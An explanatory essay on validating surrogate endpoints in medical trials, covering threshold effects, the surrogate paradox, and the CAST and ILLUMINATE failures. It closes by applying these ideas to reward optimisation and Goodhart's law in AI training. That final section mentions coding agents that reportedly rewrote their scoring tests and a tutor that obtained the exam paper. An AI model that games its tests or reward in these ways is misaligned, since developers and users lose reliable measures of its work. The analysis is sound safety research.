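*How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* (Sofeu and Rondeau, 2020) relays two objections to judging a surrogate by its trial-level $R^2$ alone. First, no surrogate reaches an $R^2$ of 1 in practice, and it's unclear what lower value would be high enough. Second, when $R^2$ is below 1, some uncertainty about $\Delta T$ remains however many patients join the new trial, whereas researchers who measure $T$ directly can reduce the uncertainty as far as their budget allows.

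Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a measure that is easier to use. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can confidently predict some benefit on the true endpoint. Suppose that earlier trials give the line

$$\text{predicted effect on } T = -0.05 + 0.5s$$

where $s$ is the effect on the surrogate and positive numbers mean benefit. Suppose also that the 95% prediction band extends 0.2 either side of the line. (Real bands widen towards the ends, but a constant width keeps the arithmetic simple.)

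| Effect on the surrogate ($s$) | Predicted effect on $T$ | Prediction band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 to 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.55 |

The lower edge of the band is $-0.25 + 0.5s$, which is above zero only when $s$ exceeds 0.5. If $s$ is 0.3, the drug probably helps, but the band still includes harm. The new trial also has to estimate $s$. If its estimate is 0.6 with a margin of 0.15 either way, the true value could be 0.45, so the trial hasn't shown that $s$ exceeds 0.5. A larger trial would narrow that margin but not the band.

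The threshold has a practical meaning that $R^2$ lacks, because researchers can compare it with the effects drugs usually have on the surrogate. If no drug in the class has ever moved the surrogate by more than 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 makes the surrogate useless for showing benefit, however high its $R^2$. Something similar happened in one of the smaller ovarian cancer trials, which had 274 patients and an estimated effect of 0.25 on the logarithm of time to progression. The model predicted an effect of 0.17 on the logarithm of survival, near the observed 0.14, but the standard error of 0.13 was too large to rule out zero effect, even with a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.94.

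### A success in colon cancer

Surgeons can often remove a colon cancer that hasn't spread to other organs. Many patients then have adjuvant chemotherapy, which is meant to kill any cancer cells that surgery missed. Trials of these drugs traditionally followed patients for five years to see how many survived. Trials can measure disease-free survival sooner. This is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies from any cause, whichever happens first.

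In 2005 Daniel Sargent and colleagues tested whether disease-free survival after three years could replace overall survival after five. They pooled the records of 20,898 patients from 18 trials, which mostly compared regimens based on the drug fluorouracil. The timing of recurrence and death supported the surrogate. Recurrence rates were 12%, 14%, 8%, 5% and 3% in the first five years, so 80% of recurrences came within three years. Of the patients whose cancer returned in that time, 91% died within five years, and the median time from recurrence to death was 12 months.

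Treatment effects on the two endpoints also agreed. Across the trials, the hazard ratios for disease-free survival and overall survival had a correlation of 0.92 ($R^2$ of about 0.85). In 23 of 25 comparisons between a new treatment and a control, significance tests on the two endpoints led to the same conclusion. Part of this agreement arises because every death counts towards both endpoints. Sargent and colleagues warned that a barely significant gain in disease-free survival might not bring a significant gain in overall survival.

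Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, put a number on that warning. Using ten trials with 10,255 patients, they fitted the line

$$\log HR_{\text{survival}} = 0.02 + 0.97 \times \log HR_{\text{disease-free}}$$

The slope of 0.97 means that nearly all of a drug's effect on disease-free survival carried over to overall survival. The surrogate threshold effect was a hazard ratio of 0.93. A new trial can therefore predict longer survival only if the whole confidence interval for its disease-free survival hazard ratio lies below 0.93, which corresponds to a 7% reduction in the rate of recurrence or death. Many useful drugs could meet this condition.

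As treatment after recurrence improved, patients whose cancer returned began to live longer. This could have weakened the link between disease-free survival and overall survival, because other things had more time to affect when patients died. Yin, Salem and colleagues therefore repeated the test on nine trials from 1998 to 2009, with 18,396 patients, in *Reevaluating disease-free survival as an endpoint vs overall survival* (2022). The trial-level $R^2$ was 0.82 by one method and 0.92 by another, and it rose when they followed survival for longer than five years. Three of the trials tested biologics, a newer class of drugs that act on specific molecules, and their results were consistent with the rest.

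### Validity depends on the treatment and the disease

The same kind of measure did worse once colorectal cancer had spread. The usual surrogate at that stage is progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. In a 2008 analysis of ten trials, Buyse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between treatment effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival. But one trial of 150 patients, with extreme benefits on both, strongly influenced the result. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.74, and the threshold for predicting a survival benefit moved from a hazard ratio of 0.86 to 0.77, so a drug would need to slow progression considerably more. They found no fault in that trial, so they kept it in.

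Later trials supported the lower figure. According to a 2022 review by Buyse and colleagues, the trial-level $R^2$ had been 0.98 when doctors had only fluorouracil-based drugs to offer after progression. In a later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients, it was 0.46. The definition of progression-free survival hadn't changed, but patients now had more effective drugs available after progression, which may have diluted the first treatment's effect on survival. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* compares 12 surrogates for survival in colorectal cancer and reports consistently strong evidence only for disease-free survival in earlier-stage disease.

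A statement such as "progression-free survival is a valid surrogate" is incomplete because the line from $\Delta S$ to $\Delta T$ summarises how particular treatments behaved in a particular disease, with the follow-up care of the time. A drug with a new mechanism may not fall on that line. In their 2000 paper, Buyse and colleagues called applying old results to a new treatment a "leap of faith" that rests mainly on biology. A company that applied the method to updates of an AI agent would have to make the same leap whenever an update changed how the agent pursued its reward.

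Predicting a new drug's effect takes less extrapolation when the trials cover a wider range of treatments. If drugs with different mechanisms and strengths all fall near the same line, the next drug is more likely to do so too. The 2008 paper recommends this kind of evidence but concedes that the standard is very demanding, since it requires a set of randomised trials of different treatments for one disease.

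### How regulators grade surrogates

Regulators have to decide before such evidence is complete. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* (Gonzalez, Swersky and Salem, 2026) describes the two grades of surrogate that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses. A "validated" surrogate can support traditional approval. A surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit can support accelerated approval, which lets a company sell the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial on the outcomes that matter to patients. If that trial fails, the drug can lose its approval.

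The lower grade doesn't require trial-level evidence. The FDA accepts pathological complete response in breast cancer for accelerated approval, despite the trial-level $R^2$ of 0.03, and asks for long-term results before granting full approval. Buyse and colleagues call this position statistically ambiguous but clinically tenable. The arrangement is reasonable if the confirmatory trial follows promptly, because the surrogate then affects only how early patients can get the drug. It's much less reassuring if the trial takes years or never finishes.

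Agencies that decide whether a health service should pay for a drug tend to ask for stronger evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement* (2025) describes a widely used ranking of the evidence for a surrogate. Biological plausibility is the weakest, an association between the surrogate and the final outcome among individual patients is stronger, and an association between treatment effects on the two in randomised trials is the strongest. Guidance for Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which Weir and Taylor (2022) quote in *Informed decision‐making*, warns against relying on the patient-level association alone, particularly when it comes from a single trial.

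Gonzalez and colleagues cite an estimate that only 23% of cancer surrogates have reached the strongest level of support, a trial-level $R^2$ of at least 0.85 with overall survival. For some of the others, researchers have too few trials to tell whether the surrogate is good. Published claims of validation are also unreliable. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, a systematic review, includes 47 studies whose investigators declared progression-free survival a valid surrogate. Only 24 reported a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.6 or more, a fairly lenient standard, and 15 gave no quantitative argument.

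### A mixed case in multiple myeloma

Multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells in the bone marrow, is an example of how these grades work when the evidence is good but incomplete. Treatment now controls the disease for so long that trials take years to show a difference in progression or survival. Doctors can instead look for minimal residual disease, the cancer cells that routine tests miss. They usually call a patient negative if sensitive tests find no more than one cancer cell in 100,000.

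Pooled trials support minimal residual disease as a surrogate endpoint. *Minimal residual disease in multiple myeloma*, a 2026 review, reports trial-level $R^2$ values between 0.62 and 0.97 in early analyses, which covered only newly diagnosed patients and included less sensitive tests. A later analysis by Paiva and colleagues, limited to 15 trials with sensitive tests, found an $R^2$ of 0.70. All of these analyses measured how well residual disease predicted progression-free survival, which is itself a surrogate for overall survival.

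Ntanasis‐Stathopoulos, Filippatos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Minimal Residual Disease Negativity as a Surrogate Endpoint for Treatment Efficacy*, looked at both progression and survival in trials with 15,304 patients. Treatments that made more patients negative for minimal residual disease tended to delay progression and lengthen survival, though the slope for survival was shallower (−0.12, against −0.20 for progression). In patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment, the slope for progression was only −0.06 and not statistically significant. Paiva and colleagues did find the association in such patients, so the evidence for this group conflicts.

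The result doesn't carry over to every blood cancer. Simon and Al-Sawaf (2026), in *Measurable residual disease is not a universally reliable surrogate for progression-free survival*, discuss an analysis of 43 trials in chronic lymphocytic leukaemia with 9,628 patients. Patients with detectable residual disease had 3.67 times the hazard of progression or death, so the measure predicted individual outcomes well. But the trial-level $R^2$ was 0.06, which means that treatment effects on residual disease explained only about 6% of the variation between trials in treatment effects on progression-free survival.

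In April 2024 an FDA advisory panel voted 12 to 0 to accept minimal residual disease as an endpoint for accelerated approval of myeloma drugs. Clinical Trials Arena's *MRD endpoint expected to usher new era for MM therapies* reports that these approvals had until then relied on the share of patients who responded to treatment, and that the panel didn't recommend replacing progression-free survival with the new measure. The FDA issued draft guidance, *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma*, in January 2026. CancerNetwork's *FDA issues guidance on MRD CR outcomes for multiple myeloma approvals* reports that, under the draft, a company can keep following patients in the same trial and use their later outcomes to seek traditional approval. This avoids the delay of starting a second trial after the drug is on sale.

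By August 2026 the FDA had used the endpoint to approve iberdomide, a capsule for patients whose myeloma has returned. The evidence came from the first 420 patients in a trial of 939 (Shah, Miandad and colleagues, 2026, *Iberdomide enters multiple myeloma care*). Of those on a combination that included iberdomide, 41% had a complete response with no detectable residual disease at some point, compared with 21% on a standard combination. Patients took iberdomide until their disease progressed, while the control group stopped one of its drugs after eight cycles, so the iberdomide group had more time to reach a deep response. Shah and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference, but they stress that nobody has yet shown that the drug helps patients live longer.

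BELLINI, an earlier trial in relapsed myeloma, is a reason to wait for the survival results. It compared venetoclax with a placebo, each added to standard treatment. Venetoclax lengthened progression-free survival, but patients who took it died at a higher rate than those on placebo. Even a perfect link between residual disease and progression wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the link between progression and survival failed. The iberdomide trial is due to report both progression-free and overall survival, and only the overall survival data can rule out the same outcome.

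## How a treatment can improve a surrogate and harm the patient

Other drugs besides venetoclax have improved a surrogate while more of the patients taking them died. In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets collected cases of misleading surrogates and traced the failures to four arrangements of cause and effect. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reprints their diagram of these arrangements, and *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) illustrates most of it with newer trials.

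### Four causal patterns

Each pattern is a set of arrows between the disease, the surrogate, the true endpoint and the treatment.

| Pattern | Arrows | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate is off the causal path | Disease → surrogate, and separately disease → true endpoint | Expecting a benefit when there is none |
| The surrogate is on one path of several | Disease → surrogate → true endpoint, and disease → true endpoint by other paths; the treatment acts only on the surrogate's path | Overestimating the benefit |
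| The treatment misses the surrogate's path | The same paths from disease to true endpoint, but the treatment acts on one that doesn't include the surrogate | Overlooking a real benefit |
| The treatment has routes of its own | Disease → surrogate → true endpoint, and treatment → true endpoint directly | Overlooking side effects, good or bad |

A surrogate can predict an outcome well without being on the causal path to it. HIV destroys immune cells called CD4 cells, and pregnant women with low CD4 counts are more likely to pass the virus to their babies. A larger amount of virus in the mother's blood both lowers her CD4 count and raises the baby's risk. Fleming and Powers point out that a dose of interleukin-2 late in pregnancy would raise her CD4 count but would not lower the baby's risk. A drug that kept the amount of virus low through birth and breastfeeding would be more likely to help.

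When a disease has several paths, a surrogate on one of them can rank treatments in the wrong order. A Swedish trial compared two whooping cough vaccines with a control injection. The Aventis Pasteur vaccine reduced cases by 85% and the SmithKline Beecham vaccine by 58%. Yet the SmithKline Beecham vaccine produced the stronger response on the two leading antibody tests. The Aventis Pasteur vaccine most likely protected better because it also provoked immune responses to parts of the bacterium that neither test covered.

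Even on the main path, it's often unclear how large an effect patients need, or when they need it. Reteplase and alteplase dissolve the clots that cause heart attacks. In the RAPID II trial, reteplase had restored full blood flow in 60% of patients at 90 minutes, compared with 45% for alteplase. But in a later trial of 15,000 patients, 30-day mortality was slightly higher with reteplase (7.43% against 7.22%). When researchers went back to RAPID II, they saw that reteplase had restored full flow in fewer patients than alteplase at 30 minutes (27% against 39%).

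A surrogate can also make a useful treatment look ineffective, if the treatment works in a way that doesn't affect the surrogate. In chronic granulomatous disease, white blood cells can't kill certain bacteria. Interferon gamma cut serious infections in patients with the disease by 70%, but it had no detectable effect on how well their cells killed bacteria in laboratory tests. The trial's designers had seriously considered using those tests as the main endpoint, which would probably have led them to abandon the drug.

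The Normal Hematocrit Trial is an example of a treatment that affects patients in ways other than through the surrogate. People with kidney failure are often anaemic, and the drug Epogen raises their haematocrit, the share of the blood that consists of red cells. The trial compared a standard dose with a high dose in 1,233 patients. In both groups, the risk of death was 30% lower for every 10 points of higher haematocrit. The high dose raised haematocrit, but it also increased the rate of death or heart attack by 30%. Among its other effects, it made blood clots more likely.

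Only some of these patterns can explain extra deaths. If a surrogate is not on the causal path to the outcome, changing it doesn't affect the outcome. A drug with no other effects then doesn't kill anyone directly, though it may waste money or displace a better drug. A treatment does direct harm only if it acts by another route or if the change in the surrogate itself harms some patients.

### The surrogate paradox

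Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, gave the surrogate paradox its name and an exact definition. The treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the true endpoint, but the treatment makes the true endpoint worse. If higher values of $S$ and $T$ are better, and $ACE$ stands for an average causal effect, the paradox is

$$ACE(Z \to S) > 0, \qquad ACE(S \to T) > 0, \qquad ACE(Z \to T) < 0$$

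Other work uses a looser definition. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, for example, requires only a positive association between the surrogate and the true endpoint. This is closer to what researchers usually know, since they can observe an association without intervening.

In 2013 Tyler VanderWeele identified three sources of the paradox: a direct effect of the treatment on the true endpoint, a common cause of the surrogate and the true endpoint, and a failure of transitivity. The toxic drug in the worked example for the Prentice criteria had a direct effect of this kind.

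A common cause of the surrogate and the outcome can make a harmful change in the surrogate look beneficial. Suppose half the patients are robust and half are frail, and a good surrogate value adds 2 percentage points to any patient's risk of death. Without treatment, 80% of robust patients and 20% of frail patients have a good value.

| Of 100 untreated patients | Robust | Frail | Average death risk |
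|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with a good surrogate | 40, at 7% risk | 10, at 27% risk | 11% |
| 50 with a poor surrogate | 10, at 5% risk | 40, at 25% risk | 21% |

Patients with a good surrogate have about half the risk of the others, because most of them are robust. If a treatment gave everyone a good surrogate, deaths would rise from 16% to 17%, although a doctor relying on this association would expect them to fall to 11%. This is a paradox only under the looser definition, because improving the surrogate is itself harmful here.

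A failure of transitivity is harder to spot because transitivity sounds like plain logic. It means that if the treatment raises $S$, and raising $S$ raises $T$, then the treatment raises $T$. This can fail because the two effects are averages, and they can come from different people. Suppose half the population is type A and half is type B, and the treatment affects $T$ only through $S$.

| | Type A | Type B | Average |
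|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the treatment on $S$ | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Effect on $T$ of raising $S$ by 1 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| Effect of the treatment on $T$ | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Multiplying the two averages predicts that $T$ will rise by 0.5. But the treatment raises $S$ only in type A people, who are worse off for it. Type B people would have gained 3, but their $S$ doesn't change. Let $a_i$ be the treatment's effect on $S$ in person $i$, and $b_i$ the effect on that person's $T$ of raising $S$ by 1. Then

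$$\Delta T = E[a_i b_i] = E[a_i]\,E[b_i] + \mathrm{Cov}(a_i, b_i)$$

In the example, the product of the averages is 0.5 and the covariance is −1, which sum to −0.5. The covariance is negative when the treatment changes the surrogate most in the people who benefit least from the change, which a trial can't detect if it measures only the surrogate.

A health assistant rewarded for its users' daily steps could run into the same problem. Walking more is good for most people, but if the users who respond to the assistant's prompts are mainly keen runners with injured knees, average steps will rise while average health gets worse.

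Chen and colleagues gave an example about irregular heartbeats, using invented numbers that *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* reproduces. The surrogate is a regular heartbeat, and the true endpoint can be read as survival.

| | 30% of patients | 70% of patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular heartbeat without the drug | 98% | 2% | 31% |
| Regular heartbeat with the drug | 79% | 99% | 93% |
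| Survival if the heartbeat is irregular | 0% | 98% | 69% |
| Survival if the heartbeat is regular | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Survival without the drug | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Survival with the drug | 77% | 99% | 93% |

The drug gives many more patients a regular heartbeat, and a regular heartbeat raises survival by 30 percentage points on average. Yet the drug lowers survival by about 5 percentage points. Most patients whose heartbeat it corrects would have lived anyway, and it disturbs the heartbeat of some who need a regular one to survive.

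### Ruling out the paradox

Chen and colleagues showed that their paradox can occur even when a surrogate meets the Prentice criterion or the principal stratification criterion. It can also occur with a "strong" surrogate, one that carries the treatment's entire effect on the true endpoint. The surrogate in the example with types A and B is strong, and it also meets the principal stratification criterion, because $T$ changes only in people whose $S$ changes.

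The Prentice criterion gives some protection against the paradox. When it holds for a surrogate with two levels, the paradox arises only if the observed association between $S$ and $T$ has the opposite sign to the surrogate's causal effect on $T$. But checking the criterion for a new treatment requires data on $T$.

A simple way to exclude the paradox is to assume that effects never change direction from person to person. If the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, a better surrogate never harms anyone, and the treatment does no harm by other routes, no patient can end up worse off. As with principal strata, no trial can confirm these assumptions. Chen and colleagues proposed conditions for "consistent surrogates", but these involve unmeasured common causes, so researchers can't test them either.

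*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* gives a condition that researchers can test in a randomised trial where the surrogate and the true endpoint each have two values. Its basic form assumes a strong surrogate, but an extension covers treatments that also act by other routes. Researchers need data on both endpoints under the control treatment, which can come from an earlier study, and data on the surrogate under the new treatment. They also need to know $\gamma$, the average causal effect of the surrogate on the true endpoint.

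Let $T=1$ mean survival and $S=1$ a good surrogate. Let $p_1$ be the survival rate if everyone had a good surrogate and $p_0$ the rate if nobody did, so that $\gamma = p_1 - p_0$. The argument has two steps:

- With the treatment, survival is at least $p_1 - P(S=0 \mid Z=1)$. The treatment leaves some patients with a poor surrogate, and at worst all of them die.
- Without the treatment, survival is at most $p_0 + P(T=1, S=1 \mid Z=0)$. Patients who survive with a poor surrogate are already part of $p_0$, so only survivors with a good surrogate can add to it.

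Subtracting the second limit from the first gives

$$\Delta T \geq \gamma - P(S=0 \mid Z=1) - P(T=1, S=1 \mid Z=0)$$

If the right-hand side is above zero, the treatment must improve survival. A second inequality, derived from the same data, can also be enough on its own. In the heartbeat example, the subtracted terms are 7% and 30%, so $\gamma$ would have to exceed 37 percentage points. It is only 30, so the condition correctly does not rule out harm.

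Many good treatments also fail this test. The non-toxic drug in the Prentice example cut deaths from 10% to 7%, but it fails because the subtracted terms are 20% and 47.5%, while a good surrogate value improves survival by only 10 points. When most patients survive whatever their surrogate value, $\gamma$ is too small for a treatment to pass. A cleverer analysis of the same numbers wouldn't help, because whenever both inequalities fail, those numbers could also come from a set of patients who are worse off with the treatment.

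Researchers can use data from many trials to estimate the risk of the paradox, even if they can't exclude it. In the example used to explain the surrogate threshold effect, a treatment with an effect of 0.3 on the surrogate had a predicted effect of 0.10 on the true endpoint, with a 95% band from −0.10 to 0.30. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a 16% chance that the treatment does harm. The chance falls to 2.5% if the effect on the surrogate is 0.5, which is the threshold in this example. These figures apply only if the new treatment resembles the ones in the earlier trials.

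### CAST: suppressing irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These people are more likely to die suddenly. Many doctors concluded that suppressing the extra beats would save lives, though nobody knew whether it did. By Fleming and Powers' account, more than a quarter of a million Americans a year were taking encainide or flecainide to suppress them.

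The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested it. The trial enrolled patients who, after a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary of the design, patients could enter the randomised trial only if a drug cut their extra beats by at least 80% and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. Of 2,309 recruits, 1,727 had responded well enough by the end of March 1989. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo.

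They stopped encainide and flecainide that year, after an average follow-up of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The death rate on the drugs was about 2.4 times the rate on placebo. Fleming and Powers describe it as a tripling, which is a little high. If the same excess had applied to 250,000 patients a year, the drugs would have caused about 12,000 deaths annually. This estimate is rough because patients in ordinary practice may have differed from those in the trial.

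Fleming and Powers think the drugs probably did harm in ways the surrogate didn't capture. The deaths fit this explanation. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but more patients taking them died of irregular heartbeats, so the drugs seem to have provoked fatal rhythms. They may also have made a new heart attack harder to survive. Nonfatal heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, but 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo. The investigators wrote that the mechanism was unknown.

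A failure of transitivity is a less convincing explanation, even though Chen and colleagues used such drugs as their example. A drug had already greatly reduced extra beats in every patient in the randomised trial. The effect on the surrogate therefore varied little from patient to patient, so any negative covariance would be small.

The extra beats may also have been more a sign of a damaged heart than a cause of death, which would put the surrogate partly off the causal path. Results from a second trial, which continued testing moricizine, suggest this. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients without it. In the long-term phase, 49 patients on the drug and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of an irregular heartbeat, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If suppressing extra beats saved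 many lives, the long-term phase should have shown some benefit, unless the drug's other effects cancelled it.

The validation methods could have shown that the evidence for the surrogate was weak, but they couldn't have predicted the harm. Doctors had an association among patients and a plausible biological explanation, but no randomised trials with enough deaths to test the Prentice criterion or estimate a trial-level $R^2$. A careful statistician in 1988 could have called the surrogate unvalidated, but finding out that the drugs were killing people took a trial of about 1,500 patients lasting less than a year.

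### ILLUMINATE: raising HDL cholesterol

The case for cholesterol as a surrogate was much stronger. Statins lower LDL ("bad") cholesterol, and randomised trials had shown that they also prevent heart attacks and deaths. People with more HDL ("good") cholesterol tend to have less heart disease. Torcetrapib blocks a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL particles, so it was expected to raise HDL and lower LDL.

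The ILLUMINATE trial compared torcetrapib plus atorvastatin, a statin, with atorvastatin alone. According to Fleming and Powers, adding torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol substantially and lowered LDL cholesterol further. But more patients died on the combination, and the trial ended early.

Torcetrapib also seems to have affected patients in ways other than by raising HDL cholesterol. It may have caused the deaths by disturbing the renin-angiotensin system, a set of hormones that controls blood pressure, and so raising patients' blood pressure. The trial therefore doesn't settle whether raising HDL cholesterol is useful. Raising it may have had no benefit, or the drug's harm may have outweighed the benefit.

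The validation methods would have had almost no data to work with before CAST. They would have had more before ILLUMINATE, but could have given false reassurance. A line fitted to statin trials, relating the effect on LDL cholesterol to the effect on heart disease, would have predicted a benefit from torcetrapib. More statin trials would have narrowed the prediction band without making the prediction more accurate for a drug with a different mechanism.

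Fleming and Powers call this use of old evidence for a new class of drugs "bridging". They warn against it when the new treatment differs from the older drugs in the size or duration of its effect on the surrogate's path, in its effect on other paths of the disease, or in its side effects. Researchers might be able to rule out such differences if they understood the mechanism well enough, but they rarely do.

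The evidence for blood pressure shows how much work it takes to avoid bridging. In 2005 an FDA advisory committee considered trials totaling about 500,000 patients. The analysis covered five classes of drug separately, since each could have different side effects. Even with this much data, a drug's effect on blood pressure predicted its effect on strokes very well, its effect on heart attacks and deaths less well, and its effect on heart failure poorly.

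Blood pressure might also have given an early warning about torcetrapib. It is cheap to measure and responds within weeks, so a short trial that recorded it alongside cholesterol could have detected the rise. Researchers would then have had one surrogate that predicted benefit and another that predicted harm, and would still have needed to count deaths to find out which effect was larger.

Even when doctors discover a harm, they may struggle to weigh it against a benefit known only from a surrogate. The FDA gave accelerated approval to natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, because it reduced relapses in short trials. Doctors later learned that it can cause an often fatal brain infection. Patients might reasonably accept that risk to delay permanent loss of mobility, but the trials hadn't shown whether natalizumab did that.

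## What changes when an agent searches for the highest score

In CAST, doctors tried up to three drugs on each patient and kept one that suppressed the extra heartbeats. This was a very small search for a high score on a surrogate. Most trials involve even less searching. For example, nobody had picked the colon cancer regimens in Sargent's trials out of millions for their effect on disease-free survival. Training an agent on a measured outcome, however, searches through a vast number of possible policies.

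The two-stage method for validation across many trials assumes that a new treatment's effects on $S$ and $T$ are a random draw from the distribution that produced the earlier ones. A policy that training has selected for its large $\Delta S$ isn't a random draw. Suppose a company tests 50 ordinary versions of its language tutor, finds a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.9, and then trains a version that beats all 50 on exam marks. The company has no data on versions that score so high, and the new one may raise marks in a way that none of the 50 did.

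*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a reward error that is small on tested examples from one that is small for every feasible policy. Strong optimisation is safe in the second case, because if the reward never differs from the true value by more than $c$, the policy with the highest reward has a true value within $2c$ of the best achievable. A correlation among tested policies gives no such guarantee, because it doesn't limit the error for untested ones.

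Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how strong optimisation also moves language models towards kinds of output that were rare in the data used to build the reward, where superficial features can dominate the score. Automatic checks have gaps too, since a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward for sound reasoning and a lucky guess.

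### The four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people optimise for the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four forms, which often occur together.

| Form | What goes wrong | Similar failure of a surrogate | A tutor rewarded for exam marks |
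|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for luck | The drug with the best early result does less well in the next trial | The top-scoring version happened to get good guessers |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a range where the old relationship fails | A drug moves the surrogate further than any drug in the earlier trials | Revision becomes so intense that learners burn out |
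| Causal | Acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal | A drug raises CD4 counts without reducing the virus | Drilling replaces learning |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | None in the action of a molecule | The tutor obtains the exam paper |

The causal form has appeared in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao and colleagues, 2022) measures how answer quality declines under strong optimisation of a learned reward, and gives answer length as an example of a causal failure. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

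Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the adversarial form of Goodhart's law with a possibly untrue story about colonial India. In the story, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. By 2026, coding agents had reportedly rewritten the tests used to score them.

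### When half the gain is real

The regressional form is the mildest. Suppose that each policy's reward is its true value plus an independent error, and that both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If a policy has reward $m$, its expected value is

$$E[\text{value} \mid \text{reward} = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{value})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{value}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}\, m = \frac{m}{2}$$

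Half of any gain in reward is real and the other half is luck. This remains true however hard the developer searches:

| Policies tried | Average reward of the top scorer | Its average true value | Average value of the truly best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As the agent searches more, the gap between reward and value widens, so the developer will be disappointed, but users keep doing better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction, which here means halving every score. Halving doesn't change which policy comes first, but the correction can change the ranking if some policies have noisier scores than others, for instance because fewer people tried them.

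Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the value. If the two are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, the expected value of policies with rewards above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m$$

With equal variances this is still $m/2$, whatever the covariance. More generally, it is positive whenever reward and value are jointly normal and positively correlated, so strong optimisation is beneficial in those cases.

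Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that the correlation weakens among the selected policies. In the example with equal variances, it is 0.71 across all policies but only about 0.25 among the top 0.1% by reward. A developer who measured the correlation only among the top-scoring policies might therefore abandon a reward that was working well.

The result is different if the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the value is still normally distributed, but the error follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve. A policy with a reward of 10 then has an expected value of about 0.4. The expected value falls to 0.2 at a reward of 20 and 0.04 at a reward of 100. A very high reward almost always comes from an extreme error, because a normally distributed value is very unlikely to be that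 large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the selected policies end up no better on average than policies chosen at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend this to four outcomes:

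| Outcome | What happens as selection gets stricter | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The reward stays informative and value reaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed value, light-tailed independent error |
| Benign | The correlation fades but value still reaches its maximum | Both normal, with value varying more than error |
| Weak | Value stays below its maximum | Light-tailed value, heavy-tailed independent error |
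| Strong | Value falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest when value is low |

In their example of the strong form, values average 1 and can't go below 0. The errors are heavy-tailed, and policies with low value tend to have the largest errors. In one version, policies with a reward above 20 have an average value of about 0.0025. A lighter error tail makes the value fall faster in this example, so judging a reward requires knowing which policies have the large errors as well as the shape of the tail.

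In the "none" case, policies differ enormously in how much good they do and the reward has only modest errors, so the highest scorers really are the best. To tell this case from the "strong" one, a developer has to know about the most extreme policies, and a test of ordinary policies includes few or no such policies.

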